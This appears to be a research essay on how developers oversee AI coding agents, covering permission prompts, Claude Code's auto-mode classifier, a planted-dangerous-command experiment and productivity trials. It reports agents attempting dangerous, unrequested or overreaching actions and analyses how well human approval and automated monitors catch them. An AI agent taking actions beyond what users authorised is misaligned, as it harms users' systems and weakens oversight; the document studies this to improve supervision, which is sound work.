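The most useful cross-check comes from DORA, which is run by Google. Google sells AI coding tools, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate distrust of them. DORA's *Balancing AI tensions* says that engineers often spend the time they save writing code on checking the output, and quotes one who complains of "babysitting the AI". That agrees with Sonar about the burden of checking, but DORA gives no figure for how many developers skip it. Kerner reports that in a survey by BairesDev, which supplies outsourced developers, 67% said reviewing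 AI code took up more of their time than a year earlier. These sources broadly agree that checking takes up more time, but there is much less evidence that developers have stopped doing it.

Few employers have the data to correct these self-reports. In LeadDev's survey, 24% of respondents said their organisations track no code review metrics, and only 22% said they track escaped defects, the faults that get past review and reach production. A team that doesn't count escaped defects can't work out what share of defects its reviews catch. CodeRabbit does count them, according to its chief executive, Harjot Gill. Most of its low-risk changes ship without human review, and an engineer who ships risky changes without asking for a review must have a human review such changes until the engineer's record improves.

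## How Claude Code users supervise a coding agent

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published several counts of what people do with its coding agent, Claude Code. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for permission by default before running commands or changing files. Users could approve or refuse each request, allow some or all actions without being asked, and interrupt the agent while it worked.

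### More automatic approval, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared new and experienced users using the product's logs from February. Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

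Anthropic interprets the two increases as a change in how users supervise the agent. In this view, new users rarely need to interrupt because they inspect each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work, monitor it and step in when something goes wrong. Alternatively, experienced users may check less and interrupt more for other reasons.

Experienced users may interrupt a larger share of turns for reasons other than closer attention. Anthropic mentions in a footnote that they may take on harder tasks, which need more input from them. Their turns may also be longer, which leaves more time to interrupt. Someone who interrupts about once per hour of the agent's work will interrupt roughly twice the share of turns if her turns become twice as long, even if she pays no more attention.

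Automatic approval also means users can no longer stop the agent by refusing a permission prompt. If a user sees five prompts per turn and refuses 3% of prompts, she refuses at least one in about 14% of turns. If she then switches to automatic approval and her interruptions rise from 5% to 9% of turns, she stops the agent less often overall. This only holds if Anthropic didn't count a refused prompt as an interruption, which is unclear from the study.

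The experienced users are also unusually heavy users. Both comparisons cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. They may have been more willing than most to approve everything from the start. Manual approval was also the default for everyone, so some of the rise in automatic approval is just people finding the setting they wanted.

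Anthropic also had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% of them, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users already had enough help (7%), wanted to do the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). If the mix is the same at every level of experience, interruptions to correct or inform the agent rise with experience from about 1.6% of turns to 2.9%. This is weak evidence of active monitoring. The published list has no category for stopping a dangerous action, though it leaves out about a third of the interruptions.

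The same study looked at agents that other companies had built on Claude. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line, but in only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Claude made these judgements too, and sometimes wrongly concluded that a person was involved, so the true figures may be lower. Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes impractical when there are very many, but mistakes are probably also hardest to spot in the most complex tasks.

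### What users watch for

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) independently collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to make their logs public. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted about 4.5% of turns, and the rate held steady over time. During the eight months of data, the share of all sessions in which an agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code rose from under 20% to over 50%. Developers therefore handed over far more of the writing without interrupting more often. The steady rate doesn't contradict the rise from 5% to 9% in Anthropic's data, which tracked interruptions as users gained experience, not as months passed.

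Most of the supervision in these logs happened after a turn ended. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46% of turns, based on a language model's classification of their messages. The rate was about the same whether the agent wrote all the code or only part of it, so people who leave all the coding to the agent still judge the results.

Users seem to judge some kinds of results better than others. Baumann and colleagues ran a security scanner over the commits and found 0.47 new weaknesses per 1,000 lines where the agent had written nearly all the code, compared with 0.15 where the person and the agent had shared the writing. Supervision may not explain the whole gap, because the projects and tasks may also differ. But the gap fits the idea that users object to visible problems, such as a button that doesn't work, and accept code with hidden ones.

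*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, 79% of whom used Claude Code. In the survey, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The most common reason for intervening was that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%). Only 34% had intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command.

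Wu and colleagues found no sign that people who gave their agents more freedom took more precautions, as might be expected if they were replacing approval with some other kind of care. They compared the freedom respondents gave agents in 11 kinds of work with how respondents handled requests for 7 kinds of action. More freedom went with more frequent approval without close review in 48 of these 77 comparisons. It did not go with more use of safeguards, such as restricted access, in any of another 110 comparisons. But none of the comparisons covered watching the agent as it works, which is what Anthropic's interpretation is about.

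Both readings can also be true of the same person. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permissions. 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, and 34% said they had grown less careful about permission prompts over time. At least 3% must have said both, and probably many more did. Together, the logs and surveys suggest that experienced users keep watch over where the work is going but give less attention to whether each action is safe.

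Anthropic already holds data that could test much better whether experienced users are monitoring the agent. Its published averages combine all sessions at each level of experience, so they don't show how often people interrupt in sessions where they approve everything automatically. If experienced users are monitoring, their interruptions should be concentrated in those sessions and come soon after the agent goes wrong, whereas users who have stopped watching should complain after the turn ends or after the commit. The test would have to compare sessions by the same person on tasks of similar difficulty.

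Even that would leave out the faults nobody noticed. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists the evidence a company would need to show that human approval is real. It includes how long people take to approve proposals, how often they edit or reject them, a sample of their reviews for someone else to grade, and planted proposals, which contain a real error but which the system blocks before they can do harm. Planted proposals measure the catch rate most directly.

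### Why a high approval rate proves nothing by itself

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company took this as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex. They may well do so, but the approval rate doesn't show it, because most commands are harmless and careful users would approve them too.

Suppose an agent asks permission to run 1,000 commands, 10 of which are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses those 10 and approves the rest, for an approval rate of 99%. The table compares this reviewer with three others.

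| Reviewer | Dangerous commands refused (of 10) | Harmless commands refused (of 990) | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10 | 0 | 99% | 100% |
| Overcautious | 10 | 20 | 97% | 100% |
| Refuses 30 at random | 0.3 on average | 29.7 on average | 97% | 3% |
| Clicks yes to everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

Two of these reviewers have the approval rate that Anthropic reported, but one stops every dangerous command and the other stops almost none. Users refuse 3% of commands, so the approval rate would prove that they miss dangerous ones only if more than 3% were dangerous. The real share is unknown. In Anthropic's February study, its model classed 0.8% of the actions taken by other companies' agents as irreversible, but that category includes actions such as emailing a customer, most of which are presumably fine.

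In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported an approval rate of 93%, so the share of refusals had fallen from 7% to 3% by August. This drop is also hard to interpret, because users may have become less careful or Claude may have proposed fewer bad commands.

The commands that trigger a prompt may also have changed. By June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had set a rule letting some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. Users who approve everything have a good reason to switch prompts off, and they then no longer count towards the 97%, which would make the remaining users look more careful than users in general. On the other hand, users who allow routine commands by rule will mostly see prompts for unusual ones, where a 97% approval rate would be more worrying.

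### Why users reject plans more often than commands

Claude Code can also write a plan before it starts and ask the user to approve it. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of plans. They reject only 3% of single commands. This difference shows that people don't approve whatever appears on the screen, and it is better evidence about attention than either rate alone.

Part of the difference probably comes from what the agent shows the user. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which reviews how agents ask for approval, reports that plans and previews of edits give people the most information, while the usual prompt, a raw one-line command, gives them the least. For example, a request to run a script may show the script's name but not what it will do.

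*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without approval prompts, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information (a few reports fall under both). People post reports when something has gone wrong, so these numbers don't show how often a prompt that shows only a command misleads users.

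A user may reject a reasonable plan because she prefers another design or has thought of a new requirement. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes plans as moving oversight from individual steps to the overall strategy, where users most want to exercise judgement. The 39% rejection rate for plans therefore doesn't measure how often users catch mistakes either. Users can still reject more commands than plans in total. In a session with one plan and 50 prompts, they would reject 0.39 plans and 1.5 commands on average.

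Developers' accounts fit both explanations. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 77% said they look harder when the agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If they do, they could approve nearly every request and still catch most of the commands that matter.

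### The planted command

Anthropic tested this in an experiment, also reported in August. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automated classifier, a model that decides whether to block an action.

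The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table can be calculated from these figures.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
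| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so people tended to miss the same commands that the classifier missed. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone.

Catch rates also fell during a session. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is consistent with automation complacency, but testers who click quickly also get through more prompts, so those who met the dangerous command late may have been careless from the start. Randomizing when the command appeared would rule out this second explanation only if Anthropic did it by number of prompts rather than by time, and Anthropic doesn't say how it chose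 the moment.

Fatigue from a long run of harmless prompts can explain only a small part of the result, because about five in six testers approved a clearly dangerous command even early in the session.

The setting is a likely reason the testers caught so few dangerous commands. They weren't working in their own code bases, so a destructive command threatened nothing they cared about, and they may have assumed that a study wouldn't let them do any damage. A developer with a year of her own work on the machine has more reason to check. Anthropic calls the testers professional, but they may not have been experienced programmers who could read a shell command. However, they knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, while many real ones look like routine cleanup. Both conditions should have raised the catch rate. Developers at work probably do better than 13.6%,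 but they are unlikely to come close to 89%.

An independent experiment found people and an automated reviewer about equally good at blocking actions that went beyond a user's request. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which overreached in this way. One group decided whether to approve each action, a second relied on an automated reviewer, and a third set standing rules in advance. Based on the published figures, the first group blocked about 60% of the overreach and the automated reviewer about 54%. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

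The two studies differ most strikingly in how often there was something to catch. Yan's whole task had only 18 actions, and more than a third of them were overreach. In Anthropic's, a single dangerous command appeared among what could be dozens of harmless ones. Bainbridge expected people to keep watch badly when problems are that rare. Yan's prompts also described everyday actions, such as sending a message or spending money, in plain language, so participants could understand what they were approving. Real coding sessions resemble Anthropic's experiment more than Yan's in both respects.

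The classifier's 89% calls for as much caution as the testers' 13.6%. Anthropic was testing its own product, and published the result in the announcement that made the product the default. If the planted commands were of the kinds that the classifier is built to block, such as mass deletion, the test would overstate how well it works. In March, Anthropic reported a somewhat lower figure from an earlier test on real cases, in which the classifier caught 83% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in employees' sessions. Some of those actions were in the test only because an employee had refused them, so employees probably caught some that the classifier would have missed.

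A catch rate also doesn't measure false alarms, since a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. The March version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees. A fast first filter blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions, and a slower second check of the flagged actions let most of them through. The second check also let through more of the dangerous actions, raising the share missed from 6.6% to 17%.

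In the earlier example of 1,000 commands, a classifier that catches 89% of dangerous commands and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the others would stop about 9 dangerous commands and 4 harmless ones. It would approve 98.7% of all commands, a higher rate than that of the users Anthropic suspects of clicking by reflex.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real use of manual approval and auto mode, where the classifier does the approving. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from users who had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model graded how severe the harm was in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm at least as severe as damage to a live production system, from an action the user hadn't explicitly requested, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode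 sessions. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

This comparison is more realistic than the experiment, but it is weaker evidence because the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say what share of sessions in each mode its systems flag. The comparison is valid if they flag both modes equally often. But if they flag auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, perhaps because something the classifier does triggers them, then serious harm is equally common in both modes.

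Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode wasn't yet the default. People working on production systems may have kept manual approval because their work was riskier, and this alone could produce more serious harm in the manual sessions. The grader was a model, so it could have misread what the user had authorised. Anthropic found that same mistake behind most of the classifier's misses.

The experiment is therefore the main evidence. It supports the claim that people who see a long series of prompts will approve most dangerous commands, and that a classifier can catch many more of the obvious ones. It can't show how well developers spot the dangerous ones when they read every command in their own projects.

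### Automatic checking becomes the default

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans, unless users or administrators had already chosen another mode. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its other Claude apps. Anthropic's current documentation page *Choose a permission mode* lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions in recent versions on every plan. Users can still switch to manual approval, which the documentation recommends for sensitive work and unfamiliar code.

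The break-even rule for checking helps explain both the new default and the exception. Suppose again that 1% of commands are dangerous and that each prompt takes five seconds to deal with. For someone who catches one dangerous command in seven, as the testers did, and has no other protection, the prompts are worth the time if a dangerous command would take more than about an hour to fix. With the classifier already running, however, the testers would have caught only 6 more of 1,053 dangerous commands. Adding prompts is then worth the time only if a dangerous command would take more than about 24 hours to fix. That is unlikely for most work on a laptop but quite possible on a live system, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In March it had said that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" in such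 cases.

Auto mode also leaves users to check whether the code is correct. The classifier judges only whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it, so the faulty free-delivery change in the online shop would not have met its criteria for blocking. Users may also have more code to review. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its team and enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests, although these users chose the mode and may have been more productive anyway.

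When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user to allow it. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. The user then has to approve or reject actions just when the agent keeps trying things that the classifier flags as dangerous. In the experiment, testers approved 800 of the 937 commands (85%) that the classifier would have blocked. A user in auto mode has an advantage over these testers because she knows that the classifier has blocked actions, and she may read more carefully when prompts are rare. Fewer prompts may not be enough to prevent bad approvals, though. In Yan's experiment, the group with standing rules saw about 11 prompts, compared with 18 for the group without them, but approved more of the overreach.

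## Experienced developers watched at work

A product log can show that a developer approved a change, but not whether she read it or whether the tool saved her time. To find out, researchers have recorded developers' screens, watched them work and tracked their eye movements. The most detailed of these studies, a randomized trial from early 2025, found that AI tools slowed experienced developers down. That slowdown does not describe current tools, but the trial still matters because it compared what developers believed about the tools with the measured results.

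### METR's trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, with 16 developers who regularly worked on large open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 246 tasks, which averaged two hours each.

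| | Effect of AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Forecast by the developers | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

For a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, using AI increased the time to 119 minutes, but the developers thought it had cut the time to 80.

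The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. The trial is therefore much stronger evidence that AI wasn't saving these developers 20% of their time than that it was costing them exactly 19%. The raw difference was larger, at 34%, but by chance the coin flips had allowed AI on slightly harder tasks. Becker and colleagues corrected for this by treating each developer's forecast as a measure of difficulty. They fitted the equation

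log(time taken) = a + b × (1 with AI, 0 without) + c × log(forecast without AI),

where b captures the effect of AI. Developers reported the times themselves, but the lengths of their screen recordings gave nearly the same answer (a 25% slowdown, against 24% from the reported times on the same tasks).

These developers' forecasts correlated fairly well with the actual times, at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without, so they had a good idea of which tasks would be long. But they misjudged how AI would affect those times.

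### What they checked

By most measures the developers checked carefully. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor, according to data from 13 of the 16. In questionnaires, 75% said they read every line of AI-generated code, 56% said they often had to make major changes to it, and all said they changed it to some extent.

METR's researchers also labelled what developers were doing in the screen recordings at roughly ten-second intervals. In the 44 usable recordings where developers could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. This excludes testing and debugging, which the researchers labelled separately, so verification took more time in total. We can't use the 9% to confirm that three-quarters of developers read every line, because the time needed for that depends on how much code the AI wrote.

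Reviewing doesn't account for the whole slowdown either. In the example above, reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took 9% of the 119 minutes, or about 11 minutes. Without that work, the task would still have taken 108 minutes, longer than the 100 it needed without AI. Developers spent some of the remaining time prompting the AI and waiting for it.

The trial provides little evidence of how many faults the checks caught, and it has no catch rate because nobody planted faults. The finished changes looked similar in quality with and without AI. After a colleague's review, developers spent an average of 15 further minutes on changes made with AI and 9 on those made without it, but a difference that small could be due to chance.

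### Why careful checkers misjudged the tool

Developers can be well calibrated about whether a suggestion is right and still be wrong about whether the tool saves time. The trial measured only their beliefs about time saved. The low acceptance rate suggests that developers didn't accept the output without checking it, but each rejected suggestion had already taken up some of their time.

Suppose each attempt with the AI takes ten minutes of prompting, waiting and reading, and a usable suggestion saves twenty minutes of writing. If developers accept 44 suggestions in 100, those 100 attempts take 1,000 minutes and save 880. Each success still feels like a gain of ten minutes, so a developer who remembers the successes better than the failures will believe the AI is saving her time. One developer in the trial said he "wasted at least an hour" trying to solve a problem with AI before he solved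 it himself.

Developers don't correct this kind of mistake through ordinary work. They can run tests to check whether the code works, but they never redo a task without AI to see how long it would have taken.

A developer may also mistake ease for speed. One said that working with AI "felt like less effort", and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. That could be sensible for someone who cares more about effort than time. But using the AI was optional, so developers who wanted only to finish quickly and knew when AI helped should not have been slower with it available. Over-reliance therefore probably caused part of the slowdown, even though these developers rejected most of the AI's suggestions.

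### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) estimated in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that AI reduced the time returning developers took by 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true gains were probably larger than these estimates. METR (2026) concluded in its February progress report that recent models, unlike those of early 2025, speed developers up materially.

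METR distrusts its own estimates because developers avoided working without AI. More of them declined to take part than before, since the coin flip would rule out AI on half their tasks. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% told METR they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Another finished none of the tasks for which the coin flip ruled out AI.

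This kind of selection leaves out the largest gains. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on 70 tasks and 50% on 30 others, and all the tasks are equally long. The average saving is 22%, but if developers keep those 30 tasks out of the trial, it will measure only 10%. Many developers also worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to report the time spent on a single task.

The developers' reluctance to work without AI is evidence that they rely on it. In one way it is better evidence than a survey answer, because those who declined gave up the $50 an hour METR was offering for work on their own projects. Some may have declined because the first trial had paid $150, though METR believes the main reason was how much they expected AI to help. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

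A developer who refuses to work without AI may still read every line it writes, so the refusal isn't evidence of trust in its output. It isn't evidence that AI is faster either, because the developers in the first trial were also convinced that it helped them. Reliance may also make the tools look better than they are. Becker and colleagues noted in 2025 that developers' unaided skills might fade as they used AI more, as Bainbridge feared would happen to plant operators. Work without AI would then take longer, and the measured saving would grow even if work with AI got no faster.

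### What people believe now, and what METR can measure

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, founders and other technical workers between February and April. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. When METR asked about the value of the work, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. The two can differ because AI greatly speeds up some optional tasks, such as building an interactive dashboard that a research project barely needs.

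METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. They knew about the 2025 trial and may have lowered their estimates because of it, perhaps by too much. METR also looked closely at the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It could inspect public work from two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

These answers don't show how large the gap between belief and reality is today, because METR didn't time the respondents' work. The only study it knew of that had compared beliefs with measured speed in the same people was its own 2025 trial. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* gives another reason for caution, reporting a study in which developers with AI tools wrote much more code, but the amount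 of new software they released didn't increase as much.

METR has since tried a design that stops people from choosing their tasks. In its pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), everyone spent eight hours of active work making the same model-training script faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone had AI, this is the gain from a better model and can't be compared with the 19% slowdown, which compared AI with no AI. METR has also studied the question from inside a company, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

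### What professionals plan, delegate and inspect

METR's first trial measured how developers spent their time, but not how they decided what to hand over to AI. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 professionals use coding agents and surveyed 99 others between August and October 2025. The 13 had at least three years' experience, with a median of nine. Each worked for 45 minutes on a task they chose while thinking aloud, then gave an interview.

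All 11 developers who were building something new kept control of the design. Eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised a draft the agent had written, and one had the agent polish a plan he had written. They also handed over the work in small pieces. Two of the plans had more than 70 steps, but the developers never let the agent carry out more than six at a time. The typical prompt covered about two steps.

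What they inspected depended on how well they knew the area:

| Developers | Task | What they inspected |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Familiar | Every change to the code |
| 3 | Unfamiliar | The agent's decisions and the running program, but not necessarily the code |
| 1 | Unfamiliar | No agent-written code, because he wrote it himself and used the agent for explanations |

(The paper describes one of the nine familiar tasks as unfamiliar in another passage, so the split may be slightly less clean.)

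Three of the developers read less code in areas they didn't know, even though mistakes are easier to miss there. The break-even rule for checking may explain why. Reading unfamiliar code takes longer and catches fewer faults, so trying out the program can be a better use of the time. Two of the three also refused to let the agent install extra packages, and the third used a debugger to track down faults. They still risk missing problems that don't show when the program runs, such as the security weaknesses that Baumann and colleagues found in code written almost entirely by agents.

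Nine of the 13 developers read every change, and seven of those nine also tried out the program or ran tests. They were probably more thorough because two researchers were on the call. Even so, the share who read every change is close to the 75% in METR's trial who said they read every line. Both groups were small, and the researchers had chosen them for their experience.

In the survey, Huang and colleagues asked people which tasks they preferred to do with agents and which without. They then counted how many responses described agents as suitable or unsuitable for each kind of work.

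| Kind of work | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Small or simple tasks | 33 | 1 |
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Tedious or repetitive tasks | 26 | 0 |
| Writing tests | 19 | 2 |
| High-level planning | 13 | 23 |
| Writing code that needs no changes or checks | 5 | 23 |
| Complex tasks | 3 | 16 |
| Business logic or work that needs domain knowledge | 2 | 15 |
| High-stakes or privacy-sensitive tasks | 0 | 8 |

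The questions were open-ended, so the 8 in the last row doesn't mean that the other 91 people would give high-stakes work to an agent. The online shop's free-delivery rule was a small, simple task, but it was also business logic, where the agent lacks knowledge that the developer has. Most respondents would presumably have watched the agent closely if they had recognised the task as business logic rather than as something small and simple.

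The sample leans towards enthusiasts, because Huang and colleagues recruited people who had been active in AI-related projects on GitHub, and only 6% responded. Even so, no respondent thought agents should work completely on their own. But the models in the study were from 2025, and Huang and colleagues expected better tools to reduce the need for line-by-line review.

Like METR, the researchers can't say how well the checks worked. One developer told them that agents had helped him finish a migration in three days instead of two weeks, and added, "I don't think we've caught a single bug". He meant it as praise, but the team's checks might have missed bugs.

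### Reading the code or relying on tests

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated, and the same passage had the label for some participants and not for others. This separates the effect of believing that AI wrote the code from any real difference in the code.

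Participants spent longer looking at labelled passages, up to 60% longer when the code was more complex. Their eyes moved between points in steps of about the same length, which the researchers take to mean that they read no more thoroughly. Participants may have spent some of the extra time reading the label, which included a made-up prompt that 14 of them used in their review. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers didn't score whether anyone found them. The extra attention may have been useful, because an earlier study they cite found that people who looked longer at faulty code found more faults.

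Another study cited by Khojah and colleagues found that reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when they believed a machine had written the change. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that some cope with code that is hard to review by treating test results as a guarantee that it is correct.

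METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the agent-written changes that passed the tests in a widely used benchmark. The tests therefore left out much of what maintainers look for. Maintainers can reject a change for reasons other than faults, so the finding doesn't mean that half the changes were wrong.

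Developers may also be asking the agent to check its work instead of checking it themselves. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) observed ten experienced developers using GitHub Copilot on code they didn't know, and sorted them into types. The types that asked the agent to check itself most often did the least testing of their own, though with ten people this could easily be a coincidence. One developer couldn't afterwards explain a solution that passed most of the tests, while another could explain theirs well even though it passed few.

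In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with known faults, tracking people's gaze, heart rate and clicks while they supervised a coding agent. The agent produced either correct code, code that visibly failed its checks, or code with a defect that the checks missed. The design distinguishes between people who only glance at the code, those who evaluate it properly, and those who find and fix the defect. The undetected defect is the hardest test, because a developer who treats passing checks as a guarantee has no reason to look for it.

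## Code merged without a person reading every line: GitHub pull requests and the Bun rewrite

GitHub records who opened each pull request to a public project, what reviewers wrote and when somebody merged it. Like product logs, these records don't show whether anyone read the code. The best evidence on that comes from two very large rewrites in 2026, of the programming tool Bun and of GitHub's Copilot software, in which agents wrote more code than the engineers could read.

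### How often projects accept agents' changes

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 pull requests made using Claude Code with 567 that the same developers had made without it in the same projects. The Claude Code pull requests date from February to April 2025 and come from 157 projects with at least 10 stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark.

| | With Claude Code | Without |
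|---|---|---|
| Merged | 83.8% | 91.0% |
| Merged with a single commit (share of those merged) | 54.9% | 58.5% |
| Median time to merge | 1.23 hours | 1.04 hours |
| Median lines added at first | 48 | 24 |
| Median length of description | 56 words without, 355 with | |
| Served more than one purpose (sample) | 39.9% | 12.2% |

The difference in the share merged is too large to put down to chance, but the differences in single commits and merge times could be due to chance. If we count rejected changes too, projects merged 46% of the Claude Code changes and 53% of the others with a single commit.

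Comparing pull requests by the same developers removes differences in skill, but it also removes the heaviest users of the agent. Watanabe and colleagues dropped 176 Claude Code pull requests because the developers hadn't made enough other pull requests to match them with. The comparison group may also include AI-written code, because the researchers found the agent's work by searching for "Generated with Claude Code", which a developer can delete.

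The number of commits is also a rough measure of whether anyone modified the code. Developers usually run Claude Code on their own machines, so they may have corrected its work several times before opening the pull request. A pull request opened with two commits counts as revised even if nobody changed it afterwards.

The revisions show that checks caught some problems. Of the 475 Claude Code pull requests that projects merged, 102 (21%) included a bug fix made after the first commit. Claude helped write the revisions in 41% of the revised pull requests, so people often had the agent correct its own work. Nobody counted the bugs that got through, so we don't know what share of bugs the checks caught.

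Watanabe and colleagues conclude that most rejections resulted from the project's circumstances, such as a teammate solving the problem another way, and not from flaws in the code. Their data don't support a claim about most rejections, because 59 of the 92 rejected pull requests had no explanation. Only one was explicitly closed because somebody lacked confidence in AI-generated code.

### A much larger dataset

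*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) is a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents from 116,211 projects. Agents are identified by their account names, labels or the data attached to their commits (*Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, 2026), so the dataset misses code that a developer copied from a chatbot and submitted under her own name.

Most papers that use AIDev study a subset of 33,596 pull requests, 3.6% of the dataset's pull requests, from 2,807 projects with more than 100 stars. OpenAI's Codex wrote 65% of this subset and Claude Code 1.4%, so an average for "AI agents" mostly reflects Codex. The data also stop at 1 August 2025, as *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) notes, so they provide little evidence of how good current agents are.

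Acceptance rates for different agents are hard to compare because people first see the code at different points. A Claude Code user can throw away three bad attempts and open a pull request for the fourth. With GitHub's Copilot agent, a maintainer assigns a task and the agent opens the pull request itself, so its bad attempts are public too. Copilot would have a lower acceptance rate even if both agents wrote equally good code and reviewers were equally strict.

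Microsoft published results for Copilot's agent in dotnet/runtime, the core of its .NET programming platform. Over ten months the agent opened 878 pull requests, and the team merged 535 of them (61%). A summary on daily.dev gives a success rate of 67.9%, which probably leaves out pull requests that were still open. The rate was 84.7% for cleaning up and removing code and 54.5% for making code faster. The team also found that reviewing code had replaced writing it as the bottleneck, much as developers told Sonar.

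### Why a missing comment doesn't prove missing review

AIDev includes comments and reviews only for the subset of better-known projects, so it can't show how many of the other 96% of its pull requests had no visible human review. According to *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), He and colleagues found that automated review has overtaken human review in projects that adopted coding agents.

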